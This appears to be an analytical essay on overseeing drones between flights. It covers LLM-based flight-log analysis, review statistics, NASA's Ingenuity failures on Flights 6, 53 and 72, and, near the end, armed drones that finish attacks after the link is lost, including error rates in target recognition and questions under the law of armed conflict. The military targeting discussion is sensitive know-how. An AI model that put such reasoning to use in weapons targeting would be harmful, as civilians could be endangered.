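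A check can also find the moment when a drone could no longer complete its flight, which may come well before the drone breaks a limit. *Sleep When Everything Looks Fine* (2023) shows this with a drone that has to reach certain heights at certain times. In the trace that fails, the monitor marks the point after which the drone can no longer complete its task. On the illustrative flight, this would be the last moment when the drone could still reach a landing site, and a reviewer would learn more from it than from the later moment when the battery ran out.

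Limits alone still miss poor flying that stays within them. *Quantifying Pilot Operational Deviations Based on Flight Data via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares a pilot who descends steadily at 700 feet per minute with one who swings between 400 and 1,000, and neither triggers an alarm. A drone can also deteriorate without crossing a limit. Suppose the illustrative drone normally lands with 200 seconds of flight time left, the operator's minimum is 100, and an ageing battery reduces the time left by a further 3 seconds with each flight. The first 33 flights pass. A graph of those flights would show the decline within a couple of weeks, but an operator watching any one of them live would probably not notice it.

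### What automatic log analysis finds

Written rules cover only faults that someone expected, so researchers have begun to give flight logs to large language models. In *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated seven PX4 flights, each with a different failure, such as a faulty gyroscope or a low battery. Their system selects relevant values from the hundreds in a log, plots them and writes a report. It identified the failure in all seven logs.

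Catching seven failures out of seven is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with missing about one in three. Every log contained a failure, so the experiment could not measure the false alarm rate. Some reports were worded tentatively, for example that a jump in altitude "could be due to a sensor error". The four developers who tried the system valued it mainly as a quick way to find where to start looking.

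Liang and colleagues built a system that reads the autopilot's code, proposes a possible flaw, writes a test, runs it in simulation and has a language model analyse the log. They tried the log analyser on 50 simulated PX4 and ArduPilot logs, half with confirmed flaws and half from sound flights. For comparison, they also ran the analyser without giving it the proposed flaw, and ran Dronlomaly, an older detector that relies on movement data such as speed and acceleration.

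| Method | Flawed logs found (of 25) | Sound logs wrongly flagged (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model looking for a proposed flaw | 19 | 3 |
| Language model without a proposed flaw | 18 | 11 |
| Dronlomaly | 4 | 15 |

Telling the model what to look for hardly changed the number of flaws it found but removed most of the false alarms. An operator should therefore ask specific questions, such as whether the drone diverted within 5 seconds, rather than whether anything looks wrong. The 25 flawed logs involved flaws that the same system had already found, so the results are little evidence about flaws it cannot find.

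Half the logs in the experiment were flawed, a far higher share than an operator would see. If 2% of the illustrative drone's flights have a fault, then in 1,000 flights, with the best error rates in the table, the software would flag about 15 of the 20 faulty flights and about 118 of the 980 sound ones. Only one alarm in nine would be real. Without a specific question, only one alarm in 31 would be real.

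People therefore still have to check the alarms. In the full search for flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, Liang and colleagues' system raised 147 alarms, and two experts rejected 40 of them. In some of those 40 cases, the model had misclassified a normal change of state as a lasting failure, although later entries in the same log showed the drone completing the action.

### How many faulty flights before a review stops them

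Suppose a fault appears in 2% of flights, and a reviewer who reads the log of a faulty flight recognises the fault 70% of the time. If the reviewer reads every log, the chance of finding the fault on any one flight is 0.02 × 0.7, or 1.4%. The expected wait is 1 ÷ 0.014, or about 71 flights, which is under two months at 40 flights a month. If the reviewer reads one log in ten, chosen at random, the expected wait is about 714 flights, or 18 months. These waits are averages, and even if the reviewer reads every log, there is a 5% chance of waiting more than about 212 flights.

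The number of faulty flights matters more than the wait. Let f be the share of flights that someone reviews, d the chance of recognising the fault in a faulty flight's log, p the fault rate and D the review delay. The expected number of faulty flights before a stop is:

N = 1/(fd) + pD

Each faulty flight has a chance fd of leading to recognition, so recognition takes 1/(fd) faulty flights on average, including the one that reveals the fault. The drone then makes D more flights before the finding takes effect, and a share p of those are faulty.

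| Share reviewed | Review delay | Faulty flights, fault rate 2% | Faulty flights, fault rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 flights | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All | 40 flights | 2.2 | 21.4 |
| One in ten | 4 flights | 14.4 | 16.3 |
| One in ten | 40 flights | 15.1 | 34.3 |

Reading more logs helps the operator most when a fault is rare. When a fault is common, acting quickly matters as much or more, because somebody soon recognises the fault but the drone keeps flying with it until the operator acts. The fault rate does not affect the 1/(fd) part of the formula, because a rarer fault takes longer to find but occurs less often in the meantime.

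N is at least 1 however good the review is, so review alone isn't enough when a single flight could kill someone.

The formula also depends on several assumptions:

- The fault rate stays constant. A cracked propeller gets worse.
- The fault leaves some trace in the log.
- Recognising the fault once is enough to stop the flights.
- The reviewer has a fresh 70% chance with every faulty log.

The least realistic assumption is that reviewers get a fresh chance to recognise a fault with each log they read. A 70% average could mean that they always recognise seven out of ten kinds of fault and never recognise the other three. Reading more logs would not help with those three, but a reviewer with different training might.

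Software can select which logs a person reads. If it flags flights at the best rates that Liang and colleagues found, and a person reads only the flagged logs, that person reads about 13% of all logs, or five a month. Together, the software and the reader recognise 0.76 × 0.7, or 53%, of faulty flights, so the drone makes about 1.9 faulty flights on average before they recognise the fault, compared with 14.3 when someone reads a random tenth of the logs. The gain would be smaller if the reader tends to miss the same faults as the software. The operator should also have someone read a few unflagged logs at random, because otherwise nobody will discover what the software misses.

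### Who should do the review

The operator's own staff can review a flight the same day. They know the valley, and may remember that a farmer parked a trailer on the landing site. But they also lose money when the drone stays on the ground, and the person reading the log may be checking a plan they wrote themselves.

The manufacturer understands the software better and can compare logs from many customers. If 50 operators each made 40 flights a month with the same 2% fault, and the manufacturer reviewed all 2,000 flights, the expected wait of 71 flights would last about a day instead of nearly two months. However, the manufacturer may prefer to blame the weather or the operator, particularly if the alternative is a recall.

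An independent reviewer has less reason to favour either of them but is usually slower. According to the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, committees that included an FAA inspector typically considered American airline pilots' safety reports once a month in the 2000s, while the airline kept the main responsibility for correcting problems. If the operator in the example waited for a monthly committee, the drone could make 40 more flights before the review.

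A reasonable way to divide the work is for the operator to review each flight before the next one and report unexplained software behaviour to the manufacturer. An independent reviewer can examine serious incidents and a random sample of the flights that the operator passed. The reviewer should choose the sample, because the operator could leave out flights that might embarrass it.

### Hindsight, summaries and pressure to keep flying

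People who know how a flight ended tend to think the ending was easier to predict than it was, which is called hindsight bias. If the drone hits a cable at km 5, a reviewer may see an obvious warning in a small sideways movement at km 4, although the same movement occurred on dozens of uneventful flights. The bias also favours lucky decisions. If a drone completes its mission but lands with 10 seconds of energy left, a reviewer may conclude that continuing was right.

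The operator can reduce the bias by hiding the outcome from the reviewer. Someone else cuts the log off just before the doubtful decision, and the reviewer writes down what the drone should do next and how confident they are before seeing the rest. Mixing in logs from ordinary flights also helps, because a reviewer who receives only accident logs already knows that something went wrong.

A reviewer who has read "no anomalies found" in an automatic summary is likely to look less carefully, and one who accepts the summary without checking will miss everything the software missed. For some flights, the reviewer should record their own findings before opening the summary. The summary should also give the time in the log behind each conclusion, so that the reviewer can check it in seconds. The operator can include old logs with known faults among the logs to be reviewed and measure how many faults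 the reviewer still catches, just as deliberately faulty flight plans are used to test the approver.

Money and deadlines affect the decision even when the analysis is good. Ingenuity's engineers could usually study one flight before the next, but a pipeline company may have a contract for 40 inspections a month. It may be tempted to check for a fault by flying ten more times, which is too few. If the fault occurs on 2% of flights, there is an 82% chance that it won't appear in ten, even if nobody has repaired anything. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below 2% would take 149 flights without the fault, nearly four months' work, and more if the reviewer sometimes fails to recognise it. Evidence that a repair worked therefore needs to come from a replay or a deliberate test as well as from flights without the fault.

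The operator can make the pressure to keep flying easier to resist by writing the grounds for stopping into the contract before work begins. The person who can ground the drone should not also be responsible for the month's income. If a manager overrules a decision to ground it, the manager should sign a written explanation for the independent reviewer to read later.

### What airlines and business jets show

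Airlines have reviewed ordinary flights in this way for decades. In flight-data monitoring, software searches the recorded data for events, moments when a value passed a preset limit. Safety staff look for patterns and give the results to crews and trainers. This is a close model for reviewing drones because staff don't have to wait for an accident to review a flight, and no one on the ground intervenes during it.

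Some of the published evidence comes from a programme for business jets. Darby (2011), in *Slippery Slope*, reports that events fell from 11.3% of flights in 2009 to 9.5% in 2010, across 46 aircraft. Among operators in their first year of the programme, 4.7% of approaches were unstabilised (for example, the aircraft was too fast or too high as it came in to land). The figures were 3.0%, 3.4% and 3.6% for operators in their second, third and fourth years, and 2.6% for those in their fifth.

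These figures suggest that review helps, but do not prove it. Darby's article mentions no comparison group of operators outside the programme, and those who stayed for five years may have been more careful from the start. Unstabilised approaches across the whole programme rose from 3.2% in 2009 to 3.8% in 2010. The results also concern events, which are far more common than accidents and only partly related to them.

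Event rates also depend on how analysts define an event. An earlier Flight Safety Foundation article on the same programme put the rate at 12.8% of flights in late 2009, down from 20.7% in the second quarter of 2008. For the later report, the analysts recalculated every year with the limits in use at the time of that report, so that a change of definition would not look like a change in safety. A drone operator who widens a limit in June should likewise rerun the checks on the flights from January to May before claiming an improvement.

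According to Darby (2013), unstabilised approaches had fallen by 2011 to their lowest rate in six years, but there was still concern that pilots were not breaking off the landing after a bad approach. Finding the problem in the data had not been enough to change what they did. A drone, unlike a pilot, has no habits to change, but it will repeat a software fault until somebody corrects it. The correction can then go to every drone at once, along with any new mistake it contains.

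### Reports from people, and the FAA's order of October 2026

The operator depends on people being willing to report what the log doesn't show, such as a technician dropping the drone or the helicopter that the camera missed, even when the mistake was their own. In a non-punitive scheme, employees can report an error or near miss without fear of discipline, usually with exceptions for serious misconduct.

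American railways have tested reporting without punishment through the Confidential Close Call Reporting System. FRA (2026), the federal rail regulator, describes it as voluntary, non-punitive and confidential. It began as a pilot in 2007 and became a regular safety initiative in 2014. According to FRA, a team of employees, managers and regulators looks for the root causes of each close call. The railway then makes changes, tracks the results and tells its staff about them. Derailments fell at three of the demonstration sites, injuries fell at one, and safety culture improved at four. The railways had volunteered, and other changes may have contributed, but the results weaken the argument that removing punishment makes people careless.

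Lessons from such schemes do not spread automatically. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the rail scheme fell short of leading practice in communicating safety information to the industry. A Flight Safety Foundation article describes how airlines had trouble combining information even within one company, because separate programmes often prevented them from matching an employee's report with the flight data. A drone operator should make sure that reports can be matched with flight logs. If a helicopter pilot reports a near miss at 10:42 over km 6, the reviewer can then look up the drone's position at that moment in a log that otherwise looked uneventful.

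Companies may also keep quiet because they fear publicity. The FAA's order of 28 October 2026 protects information that companies and other participants voluntarily give to the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between government and industry. According to AVweb, the order also covers the affiliated Drone Safety Team, and it protects safety reports, risk assessments, meeting records and information on how participants carried out recommended improvements. The public generally cannot obtain this material through freedom of information requests, and the protection can last indefinitely.

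The FAA argues in its *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) that companies would hesitate to share early and possibly unreliable information if others could publish it or use it for purposes other than safety, and that the FAA would then learn of hazards later. The agency had already protected reports from airline employees under its *Amended Designation of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Information* (2023).

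The October order does not cover possible crimes, deliberate falsification, reckless conduct or substance abuse. It restricts disclosure but does not itself rule out discipline, so a drone operator still needs a non-punitive policy for its own staff. It also covers only information given voluntarily. If the FAA adopts the Part 108 proposal to make operators report lost communications, the order would not cover those reports.

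Confidentiality also keeps information from people who live under the route. The FAA may publish findings in anonymous or combined form, but the family at the farmhouse could not use a freedom of information request to read what the operator told the safety team about a near miss over their roof. That may be acceptable if the operator would otherwise have told nobody. It is harder to justify when the operator already knows the cause and keeps flying, which is another reason to have an independent reviewer who can see the reports and ground the drone.

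## A complete case: the Ingenuity helicopter's 72 flights on Mars

NASA's Ingenuity, a 1.8 kg helicopter that flew on Mars from April 2021 to January 2024, has the fullest public record of any drone that people could oversee only before and after its flights. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Ingenuity Helicopter* gives a one-way signal delay of 15 minutes and 27 seconds over a distance of 278 million km. The longest flight lasted under three minutes, so each flight was over before the first signal from it reached Earth.

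NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built and operated Ingenuity, planned up to five test flights in 30 days. According to JPL's *After Three Years on Mars, NASA’s Ingenuity Helicopter Mission Ends* (2024), the helicopter made 72 flights in almost three years, and its rotor blades broke on the last flight.

### From the flight plan to the review

Before the launch, engineers tested early versions of the helicopter in a chamber filled with carbon dioxide at about 0.6% of Earth's sea-level pressure. A line pulled upwards to offset 62% of the weight, because gravity on Mars is 38% as strong as on Earth, and a wall of nearly 900 computer fans supplied the wind. *Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020 Ingenuity* (2024) mentions that the team also took an engineering model into the field to measure how accurately it navigated. The chamber tests reproduced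 thin air and weak gravity, but nobody knew then what terrain the helicopter would be crossing three years later.

Each flight plan was a list of waypoints. A waypoint gave a position, a height above the ground, the direction to face while moving and after arriving, and how long to hover (Roumage, Azaiez and colleagues, 2025, *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed with the Real-time Mode-aware Dataflow*). The plan for Flight 6 was to climb to 10 m, fly 150 m south-west at 4 m/s, move 15 m south while taking pictures, fly 50 m north-east and land.

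JPL sent the plan to the Perseverance rover, which passed it to the helicopter by radio. Ingenuity then ran its own checks before take-off. One was a watchdog timer, which kept the software out of flight mode if it detected a timing problem. KRDO, a Colorado news station, reports that the timer caused trouble before the first flight, and that even with a workaround it had a 15% chance of stopping an attempt. The first attempts at Flights 4 and 7 failed because the software did not enter flight mode. The team accepted this risk until an update shortly before Flight 8. A false alarm on the ground did little harm, because the helicopter stayed where it was and the team could try again.

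After each flight, Ingenuity sent its data back through the rover whenever the terrain allowed. On 26 April 2023, a hill cut off contact as the helicopter came in to land at the end of Flight 52. The team had expected this, but JPL's *NASA’s Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Phones Home* reports that the silence lasted 63 days and that the team logged the flight as a success only afterwards. Ingenuity did not fly in the meantime, so the review delay, counted in further flights, was zero. The illustrative pipeline company would have had to cancel about 84 flights to wait as long before flying again.

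Reviews and ground checks led to many small changes. After a dust storm in January 2022, the team found debris on the window of the navigation camera. According to NASA, the software could mistake the debris for features on the ground, so the team uploaded an image mask that made it ignore those parts of each picture.

A larger correction dealt with the navigation software's assumption that the ground was flat. On Flight 9 the team sent the helicopter across uneven dunes anyway, at reduced speed over the hardest part, and it landed 47 m from the centre of the target area. A later software update used elevation maps to distinguish changes in the terrain from movements of the helicopter. The team first tried this update on Flight 34, a simple 18-second hop, according to Anderson, the operations lead.

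Researchers also used the flight logs for purposes that had little to do with safety. *Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020 Ingenuity* uses the helicopter's recorded tilt to estimate the wind near the ground. An operator on Earth could use old logs in the same way to estimate the wind in a valley.

### Flight 6: one lost image

Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's chief pilot, describes the sixth flight in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*. The helicopter measured its own acceleration and rotation, and its software added up these measurements to estimate its position, speed and tilt. The control system used the estimates to adjust the rotors 500 times a second. Small measurement errors accumulate quickly, however, so the software also used a downward-facing camera to correct the estimates:

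1. The camera took a picture of the ground, 30 times a second, and the software read the time at which it was taken.
2. The software predicted where rocks and ripples from earlier pictures should appear at that time.
3. It found where they actually appeared.
4. It used the difference to correct the estimated position, speed and tilt.

About 54 seconds into the flight on 22 May 2021, one image never reached the navigation software. Every later image arrived with an inaccurate timestamp.

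Grip does not explain how the first fault led to the second, but a simple programming error could be the cause. Suppose the images and their timestamps wait in separate queues, and one image is lost but its timestamp stays. The next image then gets the missing image's timestamp, and every later image is off by one too. At 30 pictures a second and 4 m/s, the ground in each picture would be about 13 cm from its predicted place. The software would treat this as an error in its estimates and change figures that had been right.

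For the rest of the flight the helicopter changed speed and tilted back and forth, at times by more than 20 degrees, and its power use spiked. It still landed safely, within about 5 m of the target.

Grip credits two design choices. The first was a large stability margin, which kept the helicopter under control despite significant errors, including errors in timing. Earlier flights had never needed the full margin. The second was to stop using camera images in the last part of the descent. Grip says this was done to keep the estimates smooth near the ground, and Roumage and colleagues add that dust from the rotors could mislead the sensors below 1 m. Once the software stopped using the images on Flight 6, the oscillation ended, and the helicopter levelled out and touched down at the intended speed. The rotors, their actuators and the battery also had enough spare capacity for the extra demand.

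According to Roumage and colleagues, Ingenuity would switch to an emergency landing if 50 consecutive sets of camera results failed to arrive, which takes about 1.7 seconds. This rule could not detect the main problem on Flight 6, because the images kept arriving but with the wrong times. The helicopter's general stability margin protected it instead. The operator of the illustrative drone could test for such a margin by shifting the camera's timestamps in simulation and checking how large the error can get before the drone becomes unstable.

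### The repair and Flight 53

The data from Flight 6 showed a normal first leg until shortly before its end, when the oscillation began. The team traced the oscillation to the lost image. To avoid a repeat, they switched off the separate colour camera for Flights 7 and 8 while they prepared an update for the navigation computer.

JPL's *NASA's Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Flies Again After Unscheduled Landing* (2023) reports that the update reduced the effect of lost images and worked well for the next 46 flights. That count covers Flights 7 to 52, so it apparently includes two flights made before the update. Even 46 flights without a failure are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as one flight in 15.

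The problem returned on 22 July 2023, on Flight 53, when more images went missing than the update could handle. The helicopter had flown 142 m of a 203 m leg when a program called LAND_NOW landed it, 74 seconds after take-off. JPL had included LAND_NOW since the first flight to land the helicopter as soon as possible in any of a few dozen abnormal situations, so there was a fallback when the earlier repair fell short.

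Twelve days later the team made a 25-second vertical hop to collect data about the failure. The hop went well, and Ingenuity resumed normal flights, although JPL was still working to understand what had happened.

Grip's account of Flight 6 describes a single lost image, while JPL's 2023 article says the helicopter lost several. Grip's account is more detailed, but the difference matters to anyone trying to reconstruct the fault.

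### A timing analysis from outside NASA

Roumage and colleagues proposed a way an image could have disappeared. They used the Ingenuity team's published engineering papers to model the software as a network of tasks that pass data to one another at fixed rates. From this model, they calculated when each task could start and when it had to finish.

The camera software sorted its pictures into two kinds. Features in a base frame served as temporary landmarks, and the software compared each search frame with those landmarks. In the model, the two kinds of frame go through different processing steps and then rejoin a common path. The proposed fault has four steps:

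1. Frame 2 is a search frame, and filtering its features takes longer than the design allows.
2. Frame 3 is a base frame, which takes the other path and finishes first.
3. The software passes on whichever frame reaches the common path first, so frame 3 moves ahead of frame 2.
4. The next task accepts frames only in order and discards frame 2 when it arrives late.

The explanation assumes that the processor could interrupt one task to run another, that nothing checked the order where the paths rejoined, and that the software discarded late frames. Roumage and colleagues state these assumptions openly but do not test them against flight data. Their model is also simpler than the real software, in which one picture could serve as both a base frame and a search frame.

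A more serious gap is that the proposed sequence ends with the lost frame. It does not explain why all the later timestamps were wrong, the fault Grip considered more important. The analysis therefore shows how a frame could vanish in a design of this kind, but it does not establish what happened on Mars.

It is still useful to people who test drones. An engineer can slow down one task in a simulation and check whether the pictures stay in order, which is a more precise test than deleting a picture. Roumage and colleagues also plan to use their calculated times as limits for a runtime monitor, which could detect a late task before it affects the flight.

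### Flight 72: sand with nothing to track

JPL designed Ingenuity's camera navigation for flat ground with plenty of pebbles, but by January 2024 the helicopter was flying over steep sand ripples with few features. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the navigation system's failure to provide accurate data probably started the chain of events that ended the mission.

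The danger had shown up in the data two years earlier. NASA reported that the helicopter gave warnings as it landed on bare sand at the end of Flight 18, because the camera had too few features to track. The team planned to change the fault-protection settings before the next flight, to reduce the risk of a premature landing. SpaceNews, which covered the investigators' briefing in December 2024, describes what happened on the last flights:

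| Flight | What the data showed | What the team did next |
|---|---|---|
| 18, December 2021 | Too few features during the landing | Planned new fault-protection settings |
| 70, 22 December 2023 | Navigation was starting to struggle, but no worse than on some past flights | Flew again |
| 71, 6 January 2024 | An emergency landing at about 2.5 m/s sideways, five times the design value | Planned a short vertical hop |
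| 72, 18 January 2024 | Tracking failed about 20 seconds after take-off | Ended the flights |

Flight 70 shows how past success can make a warning look less serious. Ingenuity had landed safely after flying over difficult ground, outside the conditions for which JPL designed its navigation. Those flights did not show how much margin was left, but because of them, similar trouble did not seem to require grounding the helicopter.

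The team flew a vertical hop after the emergency landing, mainly to find out where the helicopter was. According to JPL, they also wanted to check its systems and photograph the area. Ingenuity did not appear to be damaged, and a similar hop had worked after Flight 53. The hop reduced the risk by shortening the distance and the time in the air, but the helicopter still had to land on the same kind of sand where Flight 71 had gone wrong. Neither JPL nor SpaceNews mentions any change to the navigation software between the two flights.

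The decision was still defensible, because Ingenuity could not leave the sand without taking off from it. Grounding the helicopter would have protected it but ended its scouting. The operator of the illustrative drone could not use the same argument for flying again after a landing at five times the design speed, because a crew on Earth could drive to the drone, inspect its blades and carry it to better ground.

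On Flight 72, the helicopter climbed to 12 m, hovered, and at 19 seconds began descending at about 1 m/s. Around one second later the camera no longer had enough features to track, and by 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground. A rough calculation suggests that 12 seconds without good camera corrections could be too long. On Mars, an undetected tilt of one degree accelerates a helicopter sideways at about 0.065 m/s². After 12 seconds it would be moving at nearly 0.8 m/s, compared with a design value for landing of about 0.5 m/s.

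### What the investigators know and what they infer

Grip said of the investigation that "you don't have any black boxes or eyewitnesses". The team had the data Ingenuity sent during the flight, the pictures it took of its rotor's shadow, and photographs the rover took from a distance. JPL did not see the severe damage to the blades until six days after the flight.

| Finding | Main evidence | How firm it is |
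|---|---|---|
| The camera ran out of features to track about 20 seconds after take-off | Flight data | Firm |
| All four blades broke about a third of the way from the tip | Photographs | Firm |
| The helicopter was moving fast sideways when it landed | Marks in the sand | Strong inference |
| The impact on a slope tilted the helicopter, and the sudden load snapped the blades | Similar breaks on all four blades, and structural analysis | Likeliest account |
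| Vibration then tore off the rest of one blade, and a surge in power demand cut the radio | A piece of blade 15 m away, and the loss of contact | Likeliest account |
| Fatigue or hidden damage from Flight 71 weakened the blades | Nothing that settles the question | Open |

The exact order of events at the landing is also uncertain. JPL first reported that contact ended about 1 m above the surface, which does not fully fit an account in which the impact came before the radio failure. SpaceNews quotes Grip as saying the team lacks the information to separate some of the details. Fatigue or earlier damage could have broken the blades just before the landing instead of after it.

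Soon after the flight, project officials suggested that the blades had hit the ground. They later rejected this explanation because all four blades had similar damage, which suggested similar loads. A pipeline operator who settled on the first plausible cause might order taller landing gear, which would not fix the navigation problem.

JPL said in December 2024 that a NASA technical report would follow within weeks. Flaherty's *NASA report on Ingenuity rotorcraft’s failure on Mars* describes the technical report as published but gives no findings about the accident beyond those in JPL's announcement. The public case for the most likely explanation therefore rests mainly on that announcement and the briefing, without the underlying calculations.

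### How much of this applies on Earth

Ingenuity flew once every 14 days on average, so its team had about 19 times as long to study each flight as the example pipeline operator has. All 72 flights together lasted about 129 minutes, half the time the example drone spends without a data link each month. A company could copy the Mars team's method and still lack the people or time to examine each flight as closely.

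A mistake also had much smaller consequences on Mars. There was nobody under the route and no other aircraft to avoid, so at worst NASA would lose a machine that had already completed its mission. LAND_NOW could therefore put the helicopter down almost immediately, whereas the same command could land the illustrative drone on a road.

Nobody tried to jam Ingenuity's radio or feed it false signals. Its navigation failures came from missing images and bare sand. Unlike these hazards, an attacker can adapt to a team's precautions by studying the published plan or the software and looking for a case that the tests missed. The three years of flights on Mars therefore provide little evidence of how well this kind of oversight would work against an opponent.

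The level of loss NASA accepted would be unacceptable on a regular inspection route. JPL counts three emergency landings during the mission and the final crash. At the same rates, the illustrative drone would make between one and two emergency landings a month and crash about once every eight weeks. The comparison is only rough, because the rates come from four events on another planet. But an operator who cites Ingenuity as proof that a drone can fly safely without live control should also mention these figures.

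In some ways, though, Ingenuity's task was harder, because it had no satellite navigation and nobody could repair it. Its team kept it flying with changes sent by radio, such as the image mask and the elevation maps. JPL also upgraded it to choose its own landing sites in dangerous terrain. These changes are good evidence that reviewing one flight can improve the next, although nobody knows how many flights the helicopter would have made without them.

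### Mars Chopper and Dragonfly

The Ingenuity investigators recommended navigation that can handle ground with few features, and more robust handling of flight data after an anomaly. Both would help a larger successor such as JPL's Mars Chopper, an early concept that would be about 20 times heavier than Ingenuity. It would fly up to 3 km in a Martian day, more than four times as far as Ingenuity's longest flight, so it could cross much more varied ground between reviews. SpaceNews reported in 2024 that there were no firm plans to build it. NASA has since tested a lightweight radar antenna for other Mars helicopters, called SkyFall, according to a JPL headline.

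The Planetary Society's *Ingenuity, NASA's Mars Helicopter* expects the lessons to inform Dragonfly, a rotorcraft that NASA plans to launch in 2028 to explore Saturn's moon Titan. Radio signals take more than an hour to travel between Earth and Saturn, so Dragonfly's controllers will also have to make their decisions before each flight and study the results afterwards. These decisions include what the craft should do if it cannot interpret its sensor readings of the ground below, because it will have landed or crashed before anyone on Earth learns of the problem.

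## Armed drones that complete an attack after the link is lost

When Ingenuity's navigation failed over bare sand, NASA lost a helicopter that had already completed its mission. An armed drone that makes a mistake without a data link can kill someone. Many small attack drones also strike by flying into the target, which destroys the drone and its flight log.

How much control a person had over such an attack depends mainly on what they had decided by the time contact ended:

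| What the person decided | What the software still does | What can go wrong after contact ends |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed location, such as a fuel depot | Flies there | Civilians arrive, or the place changes its use |
| A particular object, marked on the video | Follows the object and steers into it | The same, or the software starts following something else |
| A class of target to look for in an area, such as tanks | Searches, chooses an object and attacks it | All of these, or the software chooses the wrong object |

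Participants in UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026 had to settle how to distinguish a marked target from a class of target. According to the UN's automatic transcript of one session, the chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they supply only a category and the system determines which objects in it to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous. The chair added that what matters is what a system can do. On that reading, a drone that can search for tanks by itself would apparently be an autonomous weapon even if its crew usually marked the target for it.

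The risk to civilians also depends on how old the operator's information is when the drone reaches the target. Suppose a drone flies at 30 m/s and civilians come near the target once an hour on average, at random times. If the operator marks a vehicle from 600 m away and then loses the link, the drone arrives 20 seconds later, and the chance that a civilian appears in that time is about 0.6%. If the operator instead chooses a fixed location and the drone flies 60 km to it without a link, the flight takes 33 minutes and the chance is about 43%.

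A drone that searches for a class of target can also misidentify what it finds. Suppose an area contains 5 military lorries and 200 civilian ones, and the software recognises 95% of the military lorries but mistakes 2% of the civilian ones for military. On average it would pick out 4.75 military lorries and 4 civilian ones, so nearly half of the vehicles it might attack would be civilian.

### What Ukrainian units do

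In Ukraine, jamming is the main reason for letting a drone finish an attack alone. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst and former drone operator in Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, told Business Insider that a considerable share of the country's modern drones can lock onto a target, according to the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал. The operator finds and marks an object, and the software then follows it and corrects the drone's course until impact, even if jamming cuts off the video and the commands.

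A drone can also lose its link at the end of an attack without any jamming. Zhluktenko gives the example of the Hornet, a strike drone linked to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. The signal may drop during a sharp manoeuvre or a steep dive, and the drone then completes the attack on the target the operator chose.

Jamming may also make it harder for the operator to choose the right target. If jamming is strongest near the target, the operator has to mark the object from further away, where it looks smaller and its surroundings are harder to see. The drone then also flies for longer without a link, for example 67 seconds if the operator marks a vehicle from 2 km, compared with 20 seconds from 600 m.

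A second reason for automation, according to a representative of the manufacturer Frontline Robotics, is that one operator can control more drones at once. This helps Ukraine against a larger army, but it also leaves the operator less time to examine each target. If a drone then loses its link, nobody examines the target again before the drone attacks.

Operation Spider's Web, in June 2025, drew wide attention to drones that can complete an attack after losing their link. Ukraine's security service hid drones in lorries, moved them close to Russian air bases and launched them at parked aircraft. According to 24 Канал, drones that lost their signal continued along a programmed route and automatically struck the designated targets. The security service gave much the same account at the time but did not establish how many drones completed their attacks without a link.

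The targets in that operation suited advance planning. Bombers are military aircraft whatever they are doing, these were parked, and the planners knew the bases. If an aircraft had moved, a drone following its programmed route would most likely have hit concrete or another part of the base. If a drone lost contact while following a lorry through a village, an error would be much more likely to harm civilians.

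Most public information about these systems comes from people who make, buy or use them. Ukraine's defence ministry has said that existing technology automates up to 95% of the process of intercepting enemy drones, and that the operator only identifies the target. The figure doesn't show how often the interceptors hit the right target. It also concerns attacks on uncrewed aircraft, where a mistake is less likely to kill anyone than in an attack on a vehicle. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) cautions that public information does not always establish how much people were involved in a particular attack.

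Outside observers also describe partial automation. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that pilots still fly Ukrainian drones by hand towards the target, and that neural networks recognise objects and steer the last part of the flight. He adds that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. According to Defense Daily, Kateryna Bondar, a former Ukrainian adviser now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, is more doubtful about the technology and thinks drones able to operate with little or no human intervention still fall short of their promise. Most of the public evidence from Ukraine therefore concerns marked objects and fixed locations, and little of it covers drones that search for a class of target.

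### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

The law of armed conflict, not civil drone law, applies to these flights. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

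Suppose an operator marks a military lorry at a crossroads as the target, and jamming then cuts the link to the drone. Ten seconds later, a bus full of children stops beside the lorry. If the link still worked, the operator would see the bus and could steer the drone into an empty field. But nobody on the attacking side sees the bus, and they could not stop the drone even if they did.

It is less clear whether anyone has broken the law. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack begins when a problem "becomes apparent", and an operator who has lost the link cannot see a problem arise. The Red Cross's study of customary law, the rules that bind states whether or not they have joined a particular treaty, also describes the duty as doing everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack, and it is not feasible to stop a drone that nobody can reach. On a literal reading, an attacker could therefore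 avoid the duty by using weapons that cannot report back.

That reading leaves out the earlier duties under Article 57, which also requires all feasible precautions in choosing the means of attack. A commander who knows that the link will probably fail 600 m from the target, after which nobody can cancel the attack, has to take this into account when choosing the weapon, the moment and the place. An attack on a vehicle might then be lawful if the vehicle is isolated, but not if it is in a market. If a drone with a more reliable link is available and would do the job as well, the commander needs a reason not to use it.

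### Limits on time, area and type of target

One reply is that the people who launch the drone can limit what it does enough to make the risk of a change small. The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft that later versions replaced, listed limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of attacks that a weapon may carry out by itself. It also prohibited using a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires.

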